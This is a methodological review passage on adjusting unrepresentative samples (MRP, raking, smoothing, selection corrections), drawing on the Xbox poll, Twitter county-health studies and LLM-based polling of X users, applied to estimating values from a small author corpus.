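The Xbox researchers had so many respondents that even the rare groups were large. Gelman and colleagues doubt that a sample of about 1,000 could have corrected such extreme skews. Their analysis of the debates used 83,283 people, more than 5,000 of them women. A 500-author corpus that was 93% men would have 35 women, and a model would have to estimate from them how women of every age and level of education differ from men. Cerina and Duch similarly observe in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that recent successes with MRP on unrepresentative samples, including the Xbox study, relied on good data or large samples.

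The Xbox poll also had unusually complete data. Respondents described themselves using the same categories and answered the same question about their vote. Few corpora record so much about each author, and because authors choose their own subjects, many may never write about the value in question. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* warns that accurate forecasts would have been difficult without detailed information on both the respondents and the population. But the Xbox estimates were stable when adjusted for only sex, age, state, race and party. A corpus might therefore need only a few attributes if one of them predicts the value as well as party predicts a vote, though many moral values may have no such attribute.

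Partial pooling itself works in small samples. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested it on a Korean survey of media use with 8,675 respondents in 14 cells (two sexes by seven age bands). Kim repeatedly drew between 50 and 800 people at random, estimated the share of each cell that did activities such as watching YouTube, and compared the estimates with the full survey. MRP was more accurate than plain cell averages at every sample size. With 100 people, it was as accurate as cell averages would be with about 384. Allowing the effect of sex to vary with age made little difference for cells that had respondents.

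Kim's 95% intervals were too narrow, however. They contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 people and 82% with 800. Adding people narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the errors that came from the model's assumptions. A researcher with a few hundred authors should thus treat the interval from an MRP model as the minimum uncertainty. Kim also drew people at random from a survey designed to be representative, so the experiment shows that MRP can reduce chance error, but not whether it can correct for authors who chose themselves.

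The gains are also smaller for whole populations than for cells. *Introduction to MRP* takes 5,000 people from a US survey of nearly 60,000 and estimates support for letting employers refuse to cover abortion in their insurance plans. The full survey gives 43.4%, the plain average of the 5,000 gives 43.1%, and MRP gives 43.3%. When a sample already resembles the population, MRP can improve the national estimate only slightly, although it improves the estimates for small states. The guide then draws a skewed sample with too many men, older people and residents of Republican states. MRP brings the estimates much closer to the full survey but removes only part of the bias, even though the model includes every attribute that determined the skew.

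A more precise estimate can be less well balanced. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate approximately what weight an MRP model implicitly gives each respondent. One of its examples is a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surname. MRP lowered this to 29% for the US population, and raking lowered it to 26%. Chance error was about a quarter smaller for MRP, since raking gave some women weights above 30. But the MRP weights left certain combinations of education and decade of marriage out of line with the population, while raking happened to bring them into line, though neither method had been told to match them. The true figure is unknown, so it isn't clear which estimate is better. Still, a researcher should check the balance of important combinations after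 fitting the model, and add an interaction if they are off.

### An opt-in survey of attitudes

Votes are in some ways easy to estimate, because past votes and party loyalty predict them so well. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, tried a similar adjustment on questions much closer to values, including belief in the Bible, the death penalty, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. In July 2014 they asked 1,017 Americans 49 such questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Recruitment took about two and a half hours. The respondents were younger, whiter, more educated, more liberal and more often male than Americans overall.

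As a standard of comparison, the researchers used two high-quality sources: the General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of Americans in person, and telephone surveys by Pew. They measured the gap in percentage points for each possible answer:

| Estimate | Median gap | Root mean square gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in survey, unadjusted | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Opt-in survey, raked | 8.7 | 13.5 |
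| Opt-in survey, modelled and poststratified | 7.4 | 10.2 |

Modelling reduced the root mean square gap by a third and the median gap by less than a fifth. The root mean square gives more weight to large gaps, so the adjustment most improved the answers that were furthest off. No gap above 30 points remained. The model was an ordinary regression without partial pooling, applied to 53,760 cells, so the results are evidence for modelling cells in general more than for MRP in particular.

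Goel and colleagues point out that the two high-quality sources differed from each other by a median of 8.6 points on 12 questions that both had asked. That is a lenient benchmark for the 7.4 points, because nine of the 12 questions were about government spending and the two surveys worded them differently. In the General Social Survey, 57% wanted to spend more on the environment, compared with 34% in Pew's survey. On the six questions that all three surveys asked, the median difference from Pew was 5.8 points for the adjusted opt-in survey and 5.5 for the General Social Survey. This is better evidence that the opt-in survey did well, though six questions are not many.

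A median gap of 7.4 points is still large compared with the Xbox result. The model included party, ideology and the 2012 vote, which evidently predict how a person will vote better than they predict the person's other attitudes. The frame was also an exit poll, so the adjusted figures describe voters, while the other surveys cover adults in general.

Recruiting more people from the same website would probably not have closed the gap. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of 50 to 1,000 respondents. Accuracy improved with sample size at first, then levelled off well short of what a true random sample would achieve. They suggest that beyond a fairly small sample, most of the remaining error is bias in the surveys. In the 500-author example, the poststratified estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points. If verified authors differ from their neighbors as much as these volunteers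 seem to, the bias left after weighting could easily exceed that.

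## Twitter language in US counties: when weighting made estimates worse

Polls such as the Xbox survey ask everyone the same questions. Researchers who use texts have to work without such answers, and often have to guess who the writers are. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2022) tested survey weights on tweets by 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties. Standard weights for age or income made the language less accurate at predicting the counties' health and well-being. Weighting helped substantially only after the team modified the method.

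### Weighting the words

The tweets date from July 2009 to February 2015. Giorgi and colleagues assigned users to counties using the coordinates attached to their tweets or the location in their profiles. They kept accounts with at least 30 tweets, and counties with at least 100 such accounts.

Twitter did not publish its users' age, gender, income or education, so the team inferred these from the words in the tweets, using models from research on people who had reported these facts themselves. Inferred ages correlated at 0.86 with reported ages, and inferred gender was right for 90% of people. The income and education models were much weaker. Inferred incomes correlated at 0.41 with reported incomes, and the inferred education level, one of three, was right for 62% of people.

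The team poststratified each county's users to the census. For each of 25,000 common words, it multiplied each user's relative frequency by that user's weight, then averaged over the county's users. For example, suppose people over 50 are 10% of a county's users but 40% of its adults. If "church" makes up 0.20% of the words of users over 50 and 0.05% of everyone else's, weighting raises its estimated frequency from 0.065% to 0.11%.

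To test whether the weights helped, the team used each county's language to predict its death rates from heart disease and suicide, its average life satisfaction, and the share of its adults in poor or fair health. They condensed the word frequencies into 2,000 topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. They then fitted a regression on nine-tenths of the counties to predict the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every county. These four measures describe all residents, so language that represents the residents better should give better predictions.

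Without weights, the predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.640 on average. Weighting by age reduced this to 0.487, and weighting by income to 0.599. Gender made almost no difference (0.641), and education helped slightly (0.648). Combining all four attributes also did worse than using no weights. The team had no census table that crossed all four, so it tried raking (0.541) and multiplying the separate shares as if the attributes were independent (0.627).

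Weighting by age reduced accuracy the most, which is odd because age was one of the attributes that the models inferred best. Part of the reason may be that statisticians had already adjusted both death rates and the health measure for age differences between counties, which left little for age weights to improve. But the life satisfaction scores were averages with no such adjustment, and their correlation fell the most, from 0.445 to 0.239.

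The test may also miss some benefits of weighting. If Twitter users everywhere wrote a word twice as often as other residents, the regression would fit a smaller coefficient and the correlation would not fall. A researcher estimating one figure for a whole country has no such regression to correct this bias. The lower correlations therefore show that the weights made comparisons between counties noisier, but they do not prove that a weighted national average would have been further from the truth than an unweighted one.

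### Why the weights failed

Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems for the worse estimates. One is shrinkage in the models that infer users' attributes. The fitting procedure penalizes extreme predictions, which pulls the guesses towards the average of the people in the training data. In the average county, the median inferred age was 22.1, compared with 39.3 in the census. Pew's surveys of Twitter users imply a median of 28.8, so the users were younger than the population but older than the model inferred.

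Shrinkage leaves too few people in the outer brackets, which inflates their weights. For example, a county might have 1,000 Twitter users, with people over 65 making up 20% of adults but 5% of users. If the researcher knew everyone's age, each of the 50 older users would get a weight of 4. If the model classifies only five of them as over 65 and the other 45 as younger, each of those five gets a weight of 40, and together they supply a fifth of the county's weighted language.

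Weighting by inferred income may have corrected the sample in the wrong direction. The median inferred income was $36,437, below the census figure of $48,280, whereas Pew's surveys imply $58,660 for Twitter users. Such weights would give extra influence to users who seem well-off, although the sample probably already had too many well-off users.

The other problem is sparse data. The census tables had 11 age brackets and ten income brackets, which make 440 cells when crossed with two genders and two levels of education. Some counties had only 100 users. Because a group's share of users is the denominator of its weight, a few users more or less can change the weight drastically. In a county with 100 users where people over 65 are 20% of adults, a single user over 65 gets a weight of 20. If the model puts one more user in that bracket, the weight drops to 10. With only one user over 65, and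 the other 99 sharing the remaining weight equally, the effective sample size is about 22.

Weighting can distort word frequencies especially easily because most words are rare. If "trout" makes up 0.5% of the one older user's words and nobody else uses it, its raw frequency in the county is 0.005%. Weighting raises that to 0.1%, so one person can make the county look 20 times more interested in trout.

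### Stretching, merging and smoothing

To correct for shrinkage, the team stretched the inferred values until their distribution matched Pew's figures for Twitter users nationally. Suppose that, according to Pew, the youngest 40% of users are aged from 18 up to 30, while the youngest 40% of inferred ages run only from 18 to 21. A user with an inferred age of 20 is two-thirds of the way along the narrower range, so the method moves that user two-thirds of the way along the wider one, to 26. The order of users stays the same, so a 60-year-old who writes like a teenager still counts as one of the youngest.

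Stretching raised the average correlation for age weights from 0.487 to 0.587, but this was still worse than not weighting at all. The team then dealt with sparse brackets by merging neighbors until each bracket in a county had a minimum number of users. It did this separately for each attribute. The table shows the average correlations, with the stretched values used throughout the last five columns:

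| Weighted by | Standard weights | Stretched | Merged to at least 10 | At least 50 | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.624 | 0.636 | 0.634 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| All four, raked | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.649 | 0.647 |

Income weights were clearly better than the unweighted 0.640 only after brackets were merged, and age weights never were. With a minimum of 1,000, all the results return to roughly the unweighted level, because many counties have only one bracket left and so aren't weighted.

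Smoothing, the last repair, adds *k* imaginary users to each county and spreads them across the brackets in census proportions. They contribute no words and affect only the calculation of the weights. A bracket's share of the users becomes

(*n*c + *k* × *P*c) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n*c is the number of real users in the bracket, *n* the number in the county and *P*c the bracket's census share. In the county with one user over 65, setting *k* to 10 changes that bracket's share from 1% to 3/110, or 2.7%, and cuts the user's weight from 20 to 7.3. The effective sample size rises from 22 to 65. In exchange, older people supply only 8% of the weighted language instead of 20%. As *k* grows, all the weights approach 1.

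The best combination used stretched values, at least 50 users per bracket and a *k* of 10, and weighted by income, with education added for two of the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Unweighted correlation | Best weighted correlation | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease deaths | 0.753 | 0.769 | 4% |
| Suicide deaths | 0.614 | 0.626 | 5% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.445 | 0.542 | 53% |
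| Poor or fair health | 0.746 | 0.778 | 9% |

Variance explained is the share of the differences between counties that the predictions account for. For life satisfaction it rose from 18.7% to 28.6%, a 53% gain. The average gain of 17.8% that Giorgi and colleagues report comes mostly from this one outcome, and the other three gains are under 10%. The team chose its settings by how well they predicted these same outcomes, which probably inflates the results a little. Still, the same minimum and the same *k* worked best for all four outcomes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

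Income was the most useful attribute to weight by, even though the model inferred it poorly. Income is closely tied to health and life satisfaction, so correcting even part of an income skew can improve the estimates. How accurately a model infers an attribute is evidently a poor predictor of whether weighting by it will help.

Later studies with these repaired weights found little benefit. In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) estimated depression and anxiety from about a billion posts by 2.2 million users. Weighting brought their weekly national estimates only slightly closer to Gallup's surveys.

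*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of measuring well-being from tweets in 1,208 counties. Weighting both the Twitter users and the Gallup respondents used as a benchmark changed the correlations between the Twitter and Gallup measures by no more than 0.10. Counties that used more words from a standard list of positive emotions had lower life satisfaction, partly because "lol" and "love" were more common in less happy places. Dropping three words from the list had a larger effect than weighting, moving the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Weighting cannot correct a poor measure of what people feel or value, because it changes only how much each person's words count.

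### Culotta's 100 large counties

Simple weights had worked better in an earlier study. In *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference*, Culotta (2014) collected 4.31 million tweets by 1.46 million users in the 100 most populous US counties. He could infer gender from first names for 48% of users, and could confidently infer race from profile descriptions for 32%. He weighted users to match census shares of gender and race, and predicted 27 health-related statistics from categories of words. Weighting improved 20 of the 27 predictions and reduced the error by 4.3% on average.

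Culotta's weights avoided the sparse cells found in the larger study because each attribute had only two levels and the counties had many users, 14,500 on average and at least 845. The gender weights were also mild. In one county, women were 59% of the users with a known gender and about 50% of residents, which gives each woman a weight of 0.85. Giorgi and colleagues add that Culotta's 100 counties are mostly homogeneous urban centers, whereas their own sample included many thinly populated places.

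The inferred share of women was uncorrelated with the census share across counties (0.02). This doesn't necessarily mean the inferences were wrong, because the census share varied little, with women making up between 48% and 54% of residents almost everywhere, and a platform's users may not have the same gender mix as the county's residents. The correlation for race was 0.56.

The improvement is modest evidence for weighting. If weights made no difference, 20 or more successes out of 27 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the 27 statistics as independent, and several of them, such as child poverty, teenage births and single-parent households, tend to rise and fall together.

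### Learning inclusion rates across Europe

Weights based on a county's own users are unreliable when the county has few users. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) instead used data from many regions at once to estimate how likely each kind of person is to be on Twitter, in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*. If one in ten young men and one in fifty older women have accounts, each young man in the data counts as ten people and each older woman as fifty.

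The team did not know these inclusion rates, but it could count users by age and gender in each region and look up the region's population. In its basic form, the model is

population of region *i* = sum over groups *g* of (users of group *g* in region *i* / inclusion rate of *g*)

A multilevel regression finds the rates that best reproduce the populations of all the regions. Each country has its own rates, partially pooled with those of other countries. The basic form assumes that a group's rate is the same in every region of a country.

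Wang and colleagues fitted such models to 3.2 million users in 30 countries and predicted the population of regions they had left out. The average error was 88% when they used only the total number of users. It fell to about 60% with either age or gender, and to 54% with both. A more flexible version cut it to 33%. It used census counts for every combination of age and gender, allowed inclusion rates to vary between regions, and worked with logarithms, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

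This success is consistent with the failure in the US counties, because the European models predicted how many people live in a place, and nobody tested whether the same rates would improve an estimate of what those people think. The rates also transferred poorly between countries. When the team left out a whole country instead of one region, the best model's error rose to 81%. Someone weighting a corpus of Polish authors could not safely use inclusion rates from Germany.

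The European study avoided one weakness of the American one. Its model inferred age and gender from names, biographies and profile photos, and ignored the tweets, so the guesses could not distort a later analysis of the same language. The 500-author example shows how guessing from the texts can distort an estimate of values. Eight of the 25 older authors without a degree (cell D) express the value. Suppose software that guesses age from the texts mistakes four of those eight for young people, because the value is more common among the young. Only four of the remaining 21 authors in cell D then express it, and the weighted estimate for the population falls from 51.8% to 47.1%. Older people now seem less supportive of the value than they are, because the software counted some of its older supporters as young.

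### Fifty people per bracket in a small corpus

The minimums that worked best on Twitter, 50 to 100 people per bracket, are more than many verified corpora have for a whole group. If a group makes up 5% of the authors, a corpus needs 1,000 authors to include 50 of its members, and if the group makes up 1%, it needs 5,000. Only 20 of the people recruited for the British National Corpus were from class DE, and the keystroke corpus has 63 writers, enough for only one bracket of 50.

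Mangalik and colleagues found a similar minimum when they tested how many users a county needs in a given week. They randomly split the users in half and compared the two halves' average depression scores. The averages differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations with at least 50 users, and by about 0.1 with 200. Sampling error alone would produce gaps of roughly this size for almost any trait, so small samples of other kinds of text should be about as unstable. The team set its minimums at 50 and 200 users, and merged the smaller counties in each state into "super-counties".

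Merging can cost a small corpus more than it gains, however. The Twitter minimum applies to each attribute separately, and the 500-author example passes it, since even the smallest group, people without a degree, has 100 authors. Cell D falls short with 25. The researcher could merge it with the young people without a degree (cell B) or with the older graduates (cell C), or could smooth the weights instead:

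| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Poststratify on all four cells | 51.8% | 4.1 |
| Smooth with *k* = 10 | 52.8% | 3.9 |
| Smooth with *k* = 100 | 57.8% | 3.0 |
| Merge D with B | 58.5% | 3.4 |
| Merge D with C | 60.6% | 2.7 |
| No weights | 68.6% | 2.1 |

If the four cells are accurate, merging lowers the standard error by about one point but puts the estimate seven to nine points too high, because the merged cell keeps the corpus's own mix of authors. Three-quarters of the authors without a degree are young, although most people without a degree are older. Merging would be harmless if the two groups held the same views, but they are weighted separately because they probably do not. Light smoothing does much less harm, as does partial pooling, which gave 52.6% for the same 25 authors.

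Merging groups suited the Twitter study because noise in any county weakened its predictions, while a bias common to all counties did not. In an estimate for a single population, however, any bias directly shifts the result. A count below 50 is therefore a good reason to recruit more authors or report a wide interval, but not to merge groups automatically.

Giorgi and colleagues also had official figures for every county, so they could see that age weights made the estimates worse and which minimum worked best. A researcher who estimates values from a few hundred authors can rarely make this check. Without outside figures, the researcher can still split the authors at random, weight each half and compare the two estimates. A large gap would show that the weights are too unstable to trust. A small gap would be less informative, because two halves of a skewed corpus can agree closely and both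 be wrong.

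## Polling X users from their posts

The county studies turned tweets into word counts, but a poll needs each person's answer to the same question. Some researchers have tried to get these answers without asking, by inferring from each user's posts how that user would vote and then weighting the inferred votes to match the electorate. A researcher with a corpus of verified writing would do much the same, and elections show how well this can work.

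### Barberá's half a million users

*Less is more?* (Barberá, 2016) set out the approach before large language models could be used to read the posts. To develop a way of inferring users' traits, Barberá matched Twitter accounts to public voter registers in 15 states, accepting a match only when a name and place fit a single voter. This gave him about 200,000 accounts with known traits. A program trained on most of them got gender right for 90% of the rest, and age, in three bands, for 69%. It got party right for only 52%, compared with 38% for always guessing the most common category. Barberá suggests this is because most users don't tweet about politics or follow political accounts.

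To estimate opinion, he used a version of the program that used only the well-known accounts a person followed, so that the tweets did not influence the guesses. He collected 227 million tweets by a random panel of 500,000 American users between January 2015 and August 2016. Other programs classified each tweet about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump as supporting that politician or not, and matched human readers 71% to 74% of the time. He used a regression to predict support in every cell from users' traits, then poststratified the predictions using a survey of more than 50,000 people. But the regression treated each tweet as a separate case, so people who often tweeted about politicians counted more than others.

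### Ten posts per voter

In a March 2026 article in Royal Society Open Science, Cerina and Duch used a large language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, to infer both users' characteristics and their voting intentions. They started with three million tweets from the 2020 US campaign, posted by 492,539 users, that contained the word "Biden" or "Trump". For each user they selected, the model read the profile and some recent tweets, then chose a category for sex, age, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and likely 2020 vote, with staying at home as one option. It read ten posts from each of 4,459 users and five from each of 30,154 users. The labels cost about a cent per user or less, compared with over 70 dollars for an interview in a high-quality random survey.

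To check the model's labels, Cerina and Duch paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the users in the ten-post sample too. Of the 2,860 users whom both the workers and the model placed with one of the two main parties, only 90 were given different parties. The labels matched less well for turnout. Of the 354 users whom the workers expected to stay at home, the model labeled only 71 the same way.

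Demographic labels differed far more. Cerina and Duch calculated how the make-up of a notional 1,000 users would change if the model replaced a human rater, compared with using a second human who agreed closely with the first:

| Category | Change per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Household income above $100,000 | +590 |
| College graduates | +183 |
| Aged 18 to 44 | −402 |
| Aged 45 to 64 | +462 |
| Voted Democratic in 2016 | −264 |
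| Did not vote in 2016 | +190 |

Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so these disagreements aren't proven errors. But the model would have put at least 59% of users in the top income band, which is implausible even for a platform with many well-off members. Poststratification can't fix such mistakes because it assumes the labels are correct.

Cerina and Duch then applied MRP with a frame of 117,844 cells, defined by state and the six other traits, and estimated each state's margin, the Republican share of the vote minus the Democratic share. They did the same with the human labels, with the Mechanical Turk workers' own voting intentions, and with the American National Election Study (ANES), an expensive random-sample survey. The table compares the results with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls. The error is the root mean square across states:

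| Source | People | Error on the margin (points) | States inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X users, model read ten posts | 4,459 | 6 | 65% |
| X users, model read five posts | 30,154 | 10 | 14% |
| X users, human labels | 4,293 | 11 | 47% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 2,492 | 9 | 84% |
| ANES | 8,280 | 3 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight | n/a | 5 | 88% |

An error of 6 points is impressive for such a cheap sample, and it is close to FiveThirtyEight's error. The income labels evidently did limited harm, probably because income adds little to a prediction that already uses a person's past vote.

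But the much simpler method of adding the true national change to each state's 2016 margin did better, with an error of 3 points. Nobody knew the true change before the election, so this isn't a rival forecast, but it shows how much of the pattern across states was already there in 2016. The ten-post sample did pick up some of what was new, accounting for 22% of the differences between states in how far the Democratic vote moved and over 40% of those in how far the Republican vote moved.

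The model's training data ran until September 2021, so the national result could have influenced how it labelled the users. Cerina and Duch think this is unlikely to have mattered much, because the model labelled each user separately and nothing would have made the labels add up to that result.

### Why the larger sample was more confidently wrong

The five-post sample had nearly seven times as many users as the ten-post sample, yet 86% of the state results fell outside its 90% intervals. This was partly because it overestimated the Democratic margin by 9 points, compared with 5 for the ten-post sample. Cerina and Duch mainly blame poor labels, since the model had half as much text per user.

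The rest of the reason is that adding people narrowed the interval but left the bias unchanged, as with the extra recruits for cell D. Suppose that selection makes an estimated share five points too high on average, whatever the sample size. With 100 people and a share near 50%, the 90% interval extends 8.2 points each way, wide enough to contain the true figure in about 74% of samples despite the bias. With 700 people, it extends only 3.1 points each way and contains the true figure in about 16%.

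The Mechanical Turk survey's errors were nearly as large as those of the five-post sample, but they didn't lean toward either party on average. The survey had 2,492 respondents, so its intervals were wide, and they contained the result in 84% of states.

In Cerina and Duch's simulations, sampling more people reduced the error somewhat, even in selected samples, because chance error fell. But the gains were minimal beyond about 10,000 people, and the uncertainty intervals became less trustworthy.

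### Correcting for selection on the answer

Demographic weights can't help if, among people of the same age, income and past vote, Biden's supporters are more likely to post than Trump's. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the chance of entering the sample depends on the answer. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) corrects for it in studies of events such as wars, where researchers may collect every war but only a fraction of the peaceful cases. Cerina and Duch adapted the correction to social media.

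Suppose that people who hold a value enter a corpus at rate *s*₁ and people who don't hold it enter at rate *s*₀. Then in every cell

odds in the corpus = (*s*₁ / *s*₀) × odds in the population.

On the log-odds scale, selection adds the same constant, log(*s*₁ / *s*₀), to every cell. It leaves the differences between old and young or between graduates and others unchanged. A researcher who knows the constant can include it when fitting the model and leave it out when predicting the population. King and Zeng's formula for the constant is

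log [(*n*₁ / *N*₁) / (*n*₀ / *N*₀)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers in the sample who do and don't hold the value, and *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the same numbers for the population.

The last two numbers are the national answer, which Cerina and Duch took from FiveThirtyEight's national estimates, averaged over the campaign. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate states, since good national polls are much more common than good state polls. In their simulations, selection made ordinary MRP's estimates about nine points more biased than those from a random sample, and the correction cut this extra bias to 1.5 points. The correction worked well until about 70% of a candidate's supporters were missing from the platform.

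It worked less well on the real data, where a lean towards the Democrats remained. Errors in the national polls can't fully explain this, because the ANES sample with the same correction had no such lean.

In the 500-author example, suppose again that 32% of the authors in cell D (older, no degree) hold the value but only 20% of all such people do. The poststratified estimate is 51.8% and the true figure is 47.0%. If a researcher learns the true figure from a survey and applies the formula, the result is 32.7%, which is far too low. The formula assumes that entry into the corpus depends only on whether a person holds the value, so it attributes the whole gap between the raw 68.6% and 47.0% to selection on the value. Most of that gap comes from the surplus of young graduates, which poststratification has already removed.

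The researcher can avoid this by choosing the constant that makes the poststratified total equal 47.0%. That means dividing the odds in every cell by about 1.245:

| Cell | Authors who hold the value | After the correction | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: young, degree | 80% | 76.3% | 80% |
| B: young, no degree | 60% | 54.6% | 60% |
| C: older, degree | 60% | 54.6% | 60% |
| D: older, no degree | 32% | 27.4% | 20% |
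| Population | 51.8% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

The total is now correct only because the researcher supplied it. The estimate for cell D has improved, but the other three have got worse, because the correction spread an error from one cell across all four.

For a value, the national answer would have to come from a probability survey that asked about it. If a recent survey exists, the researcher already knows what the population thinks, and the corpus can only add detail about groups, places or people's reasons. Without one, the correction isn't available, though a rough figure may still help. Zelig, a statistical package that implements the method, accepts lower and upper bounds for the population share. Cerina and Duch suggest that an older representative survey could also be used, but a researcher who wants to know whether the value has changed since then would be assuming part of the answer.

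A correction developed for one kind of participation may not suit another, even on the same platform. Posts about the 2020 candidates under-represented Republicans, whereas *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) reports that informal polls run by Twitter users in 2016 and 2020 leaned heavily towards Trump. Regression and poststratification reduced the errors of election estimates based on these polls to as little as 1% to 2%.

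### The PoSSUM polls of 2024

For the next presidential election, the researchers left out the King and Zeng correction and put more effort into the sample. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes five polls of X users between August and October 2024. The name stands for a protocol for surveying social media users with multimodal language models, which can read both text and images. The polls used a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, so the data could not include the election result.

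People who post about candidates care more about politics than most voters do. Cerina therefore devoted half of the search to political terms and half to trending topics, and gave the model more posts by users found through the latter, since they mentioned politics less. The model screened out bots, organizations and people outside the United States, and Cerina dropped accounts that gave no location. The model then put each remaining user in a cell defined by sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. Cerina discarded users whose cell had already filled its quota. For the rest, the model inferred a 2024 vote from further posts.

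Unlike the makers of the British National Corpus, Cerina could set a quota for every combination of attributes, because about 22% of Americans use X and screening a profile costs very little. One example has 435 combinations and a target of 1,500 users. Some quotas were still empty after the poll had collected 853 users. It needed two Black men over 65 who had voted for Biden and had household incomes below $25,000, but had found none.

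MRP supplied estimates for the cells with unfilled quotas. Cerina and Duch (2024) acknowledge in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* that people in a cell who don't use X may vote differently from those who do, and that nobody observes the non-users.

The final poll, in late October, had 1,054 users. It correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 states, missing only Nevada. Its predicted margins were less accurate, with an error of 7.3 points, and its 90% intervals contained only 61% of the results. Most of the large errors were in states that were safe for one party. In the seven closest states the error was about 3 points, but the poll ranked them in the wrong order.

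These figures compare well with conventional polling. In the states that both polled, PoSSUM's error on the margin was 1.1 points lower than that of the online pollster YouGov and 2.2 points higher than that of AtlasIntel, one of the more accurate firms that year.

### What the 2020 vote contributed

The PoSSUM polls used the 2020 vote at almost every stage. It helped define the quotas. Cerina added it to the population frame using a survey of 60,000 people, then adjusted the frame to match each state's actual result. The regression included each user's inferred 2020 vote, the state's 2020 result and a term combining the two. One of the four prompts that asked the model for a user's 2024 vote also listed how the user's state had voted in 2020.

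Cerina reports no run without this information, so its contribution is unknown, but the state results allow a rough estimate. Only six states changed hands in 2024, so repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45 of 51. The final poll estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020. Adding 2.5 points to every state's 2020 margin gives the right winner in 50 of 51, the same as PoSSUM, though it misses Michigan instead of Nevada. To match PoSSUM's record on winners, the posts therefore had to supply little more than an estimate of the national shift, and that estimate was well below the actual shift of 5.9 points.

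The group estimates are better evidence that the posts added information. PoSSUM's estimate of the shift towards Trump among Black voters was 8.7 points, very close to the average of 8.4 in other polls. YouGov's was 0.5. But among Hispanic voters, PoSSUM's estimate was 1.1 points, compared with 18.9 in the other polls. Cerina suspects that the model labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because its labels reflected an assumption that minorities don't support Republicans. If so, the Hispanic group would have lost many of the voters who had moved towards Trump.

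It's also unclear how much of the estimates came from the users' posts and how much from the model. GPT-4o rated how speculative each of its labels was. Across the five polls, 2,814 of the 4,982 users had a highly speculative label for at least one trait that the regression needed. Leaving these users out made the estimates clearly worse, and Cerina argues that the model's guesses contained useful knowledge from its training. He also says the model might have done as well from demographic descriptions alone.

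Where the accuracy comes from matters a great deal for a verified corpus, though it may not matter for an election forecast. A researcher who has checked that people wrote the texts does not want a model's assumptions about what such people think.

### Values that people hold but don't write about

Votes are easier to predict than most attitudes, and easier to check because officials publish the results soon afterwards. Cerina and Duch used those results to tell that their larger sample was worse. There is no official count of how many people think they owe more to their own families than to strangers. A researcher can compare an estimate with a survey, but good surveys can differ by several points on such questions, and a gap would not show whether the estimate or the survey was wrong.

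People also leave many of their values out of what they write, and how often they write about something is evidently a poor guide to how much they care about it. Barberá searched his panel's tweets for keywords on seven political issues, including health care, immigration and terrorism. Over 19 months, 83% of the users used none of them. The rest mentioned terrorism most and seldom mentioned unemployment or the minimum wage, although economic worries often rank first when surveys ask about the country's most important problem.

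Cerina and Duch expect that polling from posts will never work for some subjects. People may avoid posting views that others would condemn, and they rarely post about things they find dull. Many widely shared values are probably too dull to post about. For example, few people post that promises should be kept, because almost everyone agrees.

Even when people discuss a subject, those who post about it may be unusual. Democratic Audit's *Political discussions on Twitter during elections are dominated by those with extreme views* (2015), which covers elections in Spain and the United States, reports that users with clear ideological leanings were much more active than others.

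The 500-author example shows how much silence can matter. In cell D, eight of the 25 authors hold the value and 17 do not. Suppose that six of the eight write about it, while only four of the 17 write against it and the other 15 authors never mention the subject. The researcher has to decide what to do with those 15:

| Treatment of the silent authors | Estimate for cell D | Estimate for the population |
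|---|---|---|
| Count them as not holding the value | 24% | 48.6% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 63.0% |
| Ask them | 32% | 51.8% |

The first two estimates differ by 14 points, though they use the same texts, the same weights and perfectly accurate labels. The difference again comes from selection on the outcome, this time among people already in the corpus. Three-quarters of those who hold the value wrote about it, compared with fewer than a quarter of the others. King and Zeng's correction would recover the 32% exactly, but only if the researcher knew those two rates. Using a language model to guess the views of people who didn't write about the value from their other writing would substitute stereotypes for their actual views.

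The posts people do write may not reflect what they think. Cerina and Duch worry that social pressure leads some users to express the opinions of those around them, though they suspect that outright misrepresentation is rare. Posts could be more or less candid than interview answers. Someone who would hide support for Trump from an interviewer may share it with followers on X, while someone who would tell an interviewer about a private habit may never post about it.

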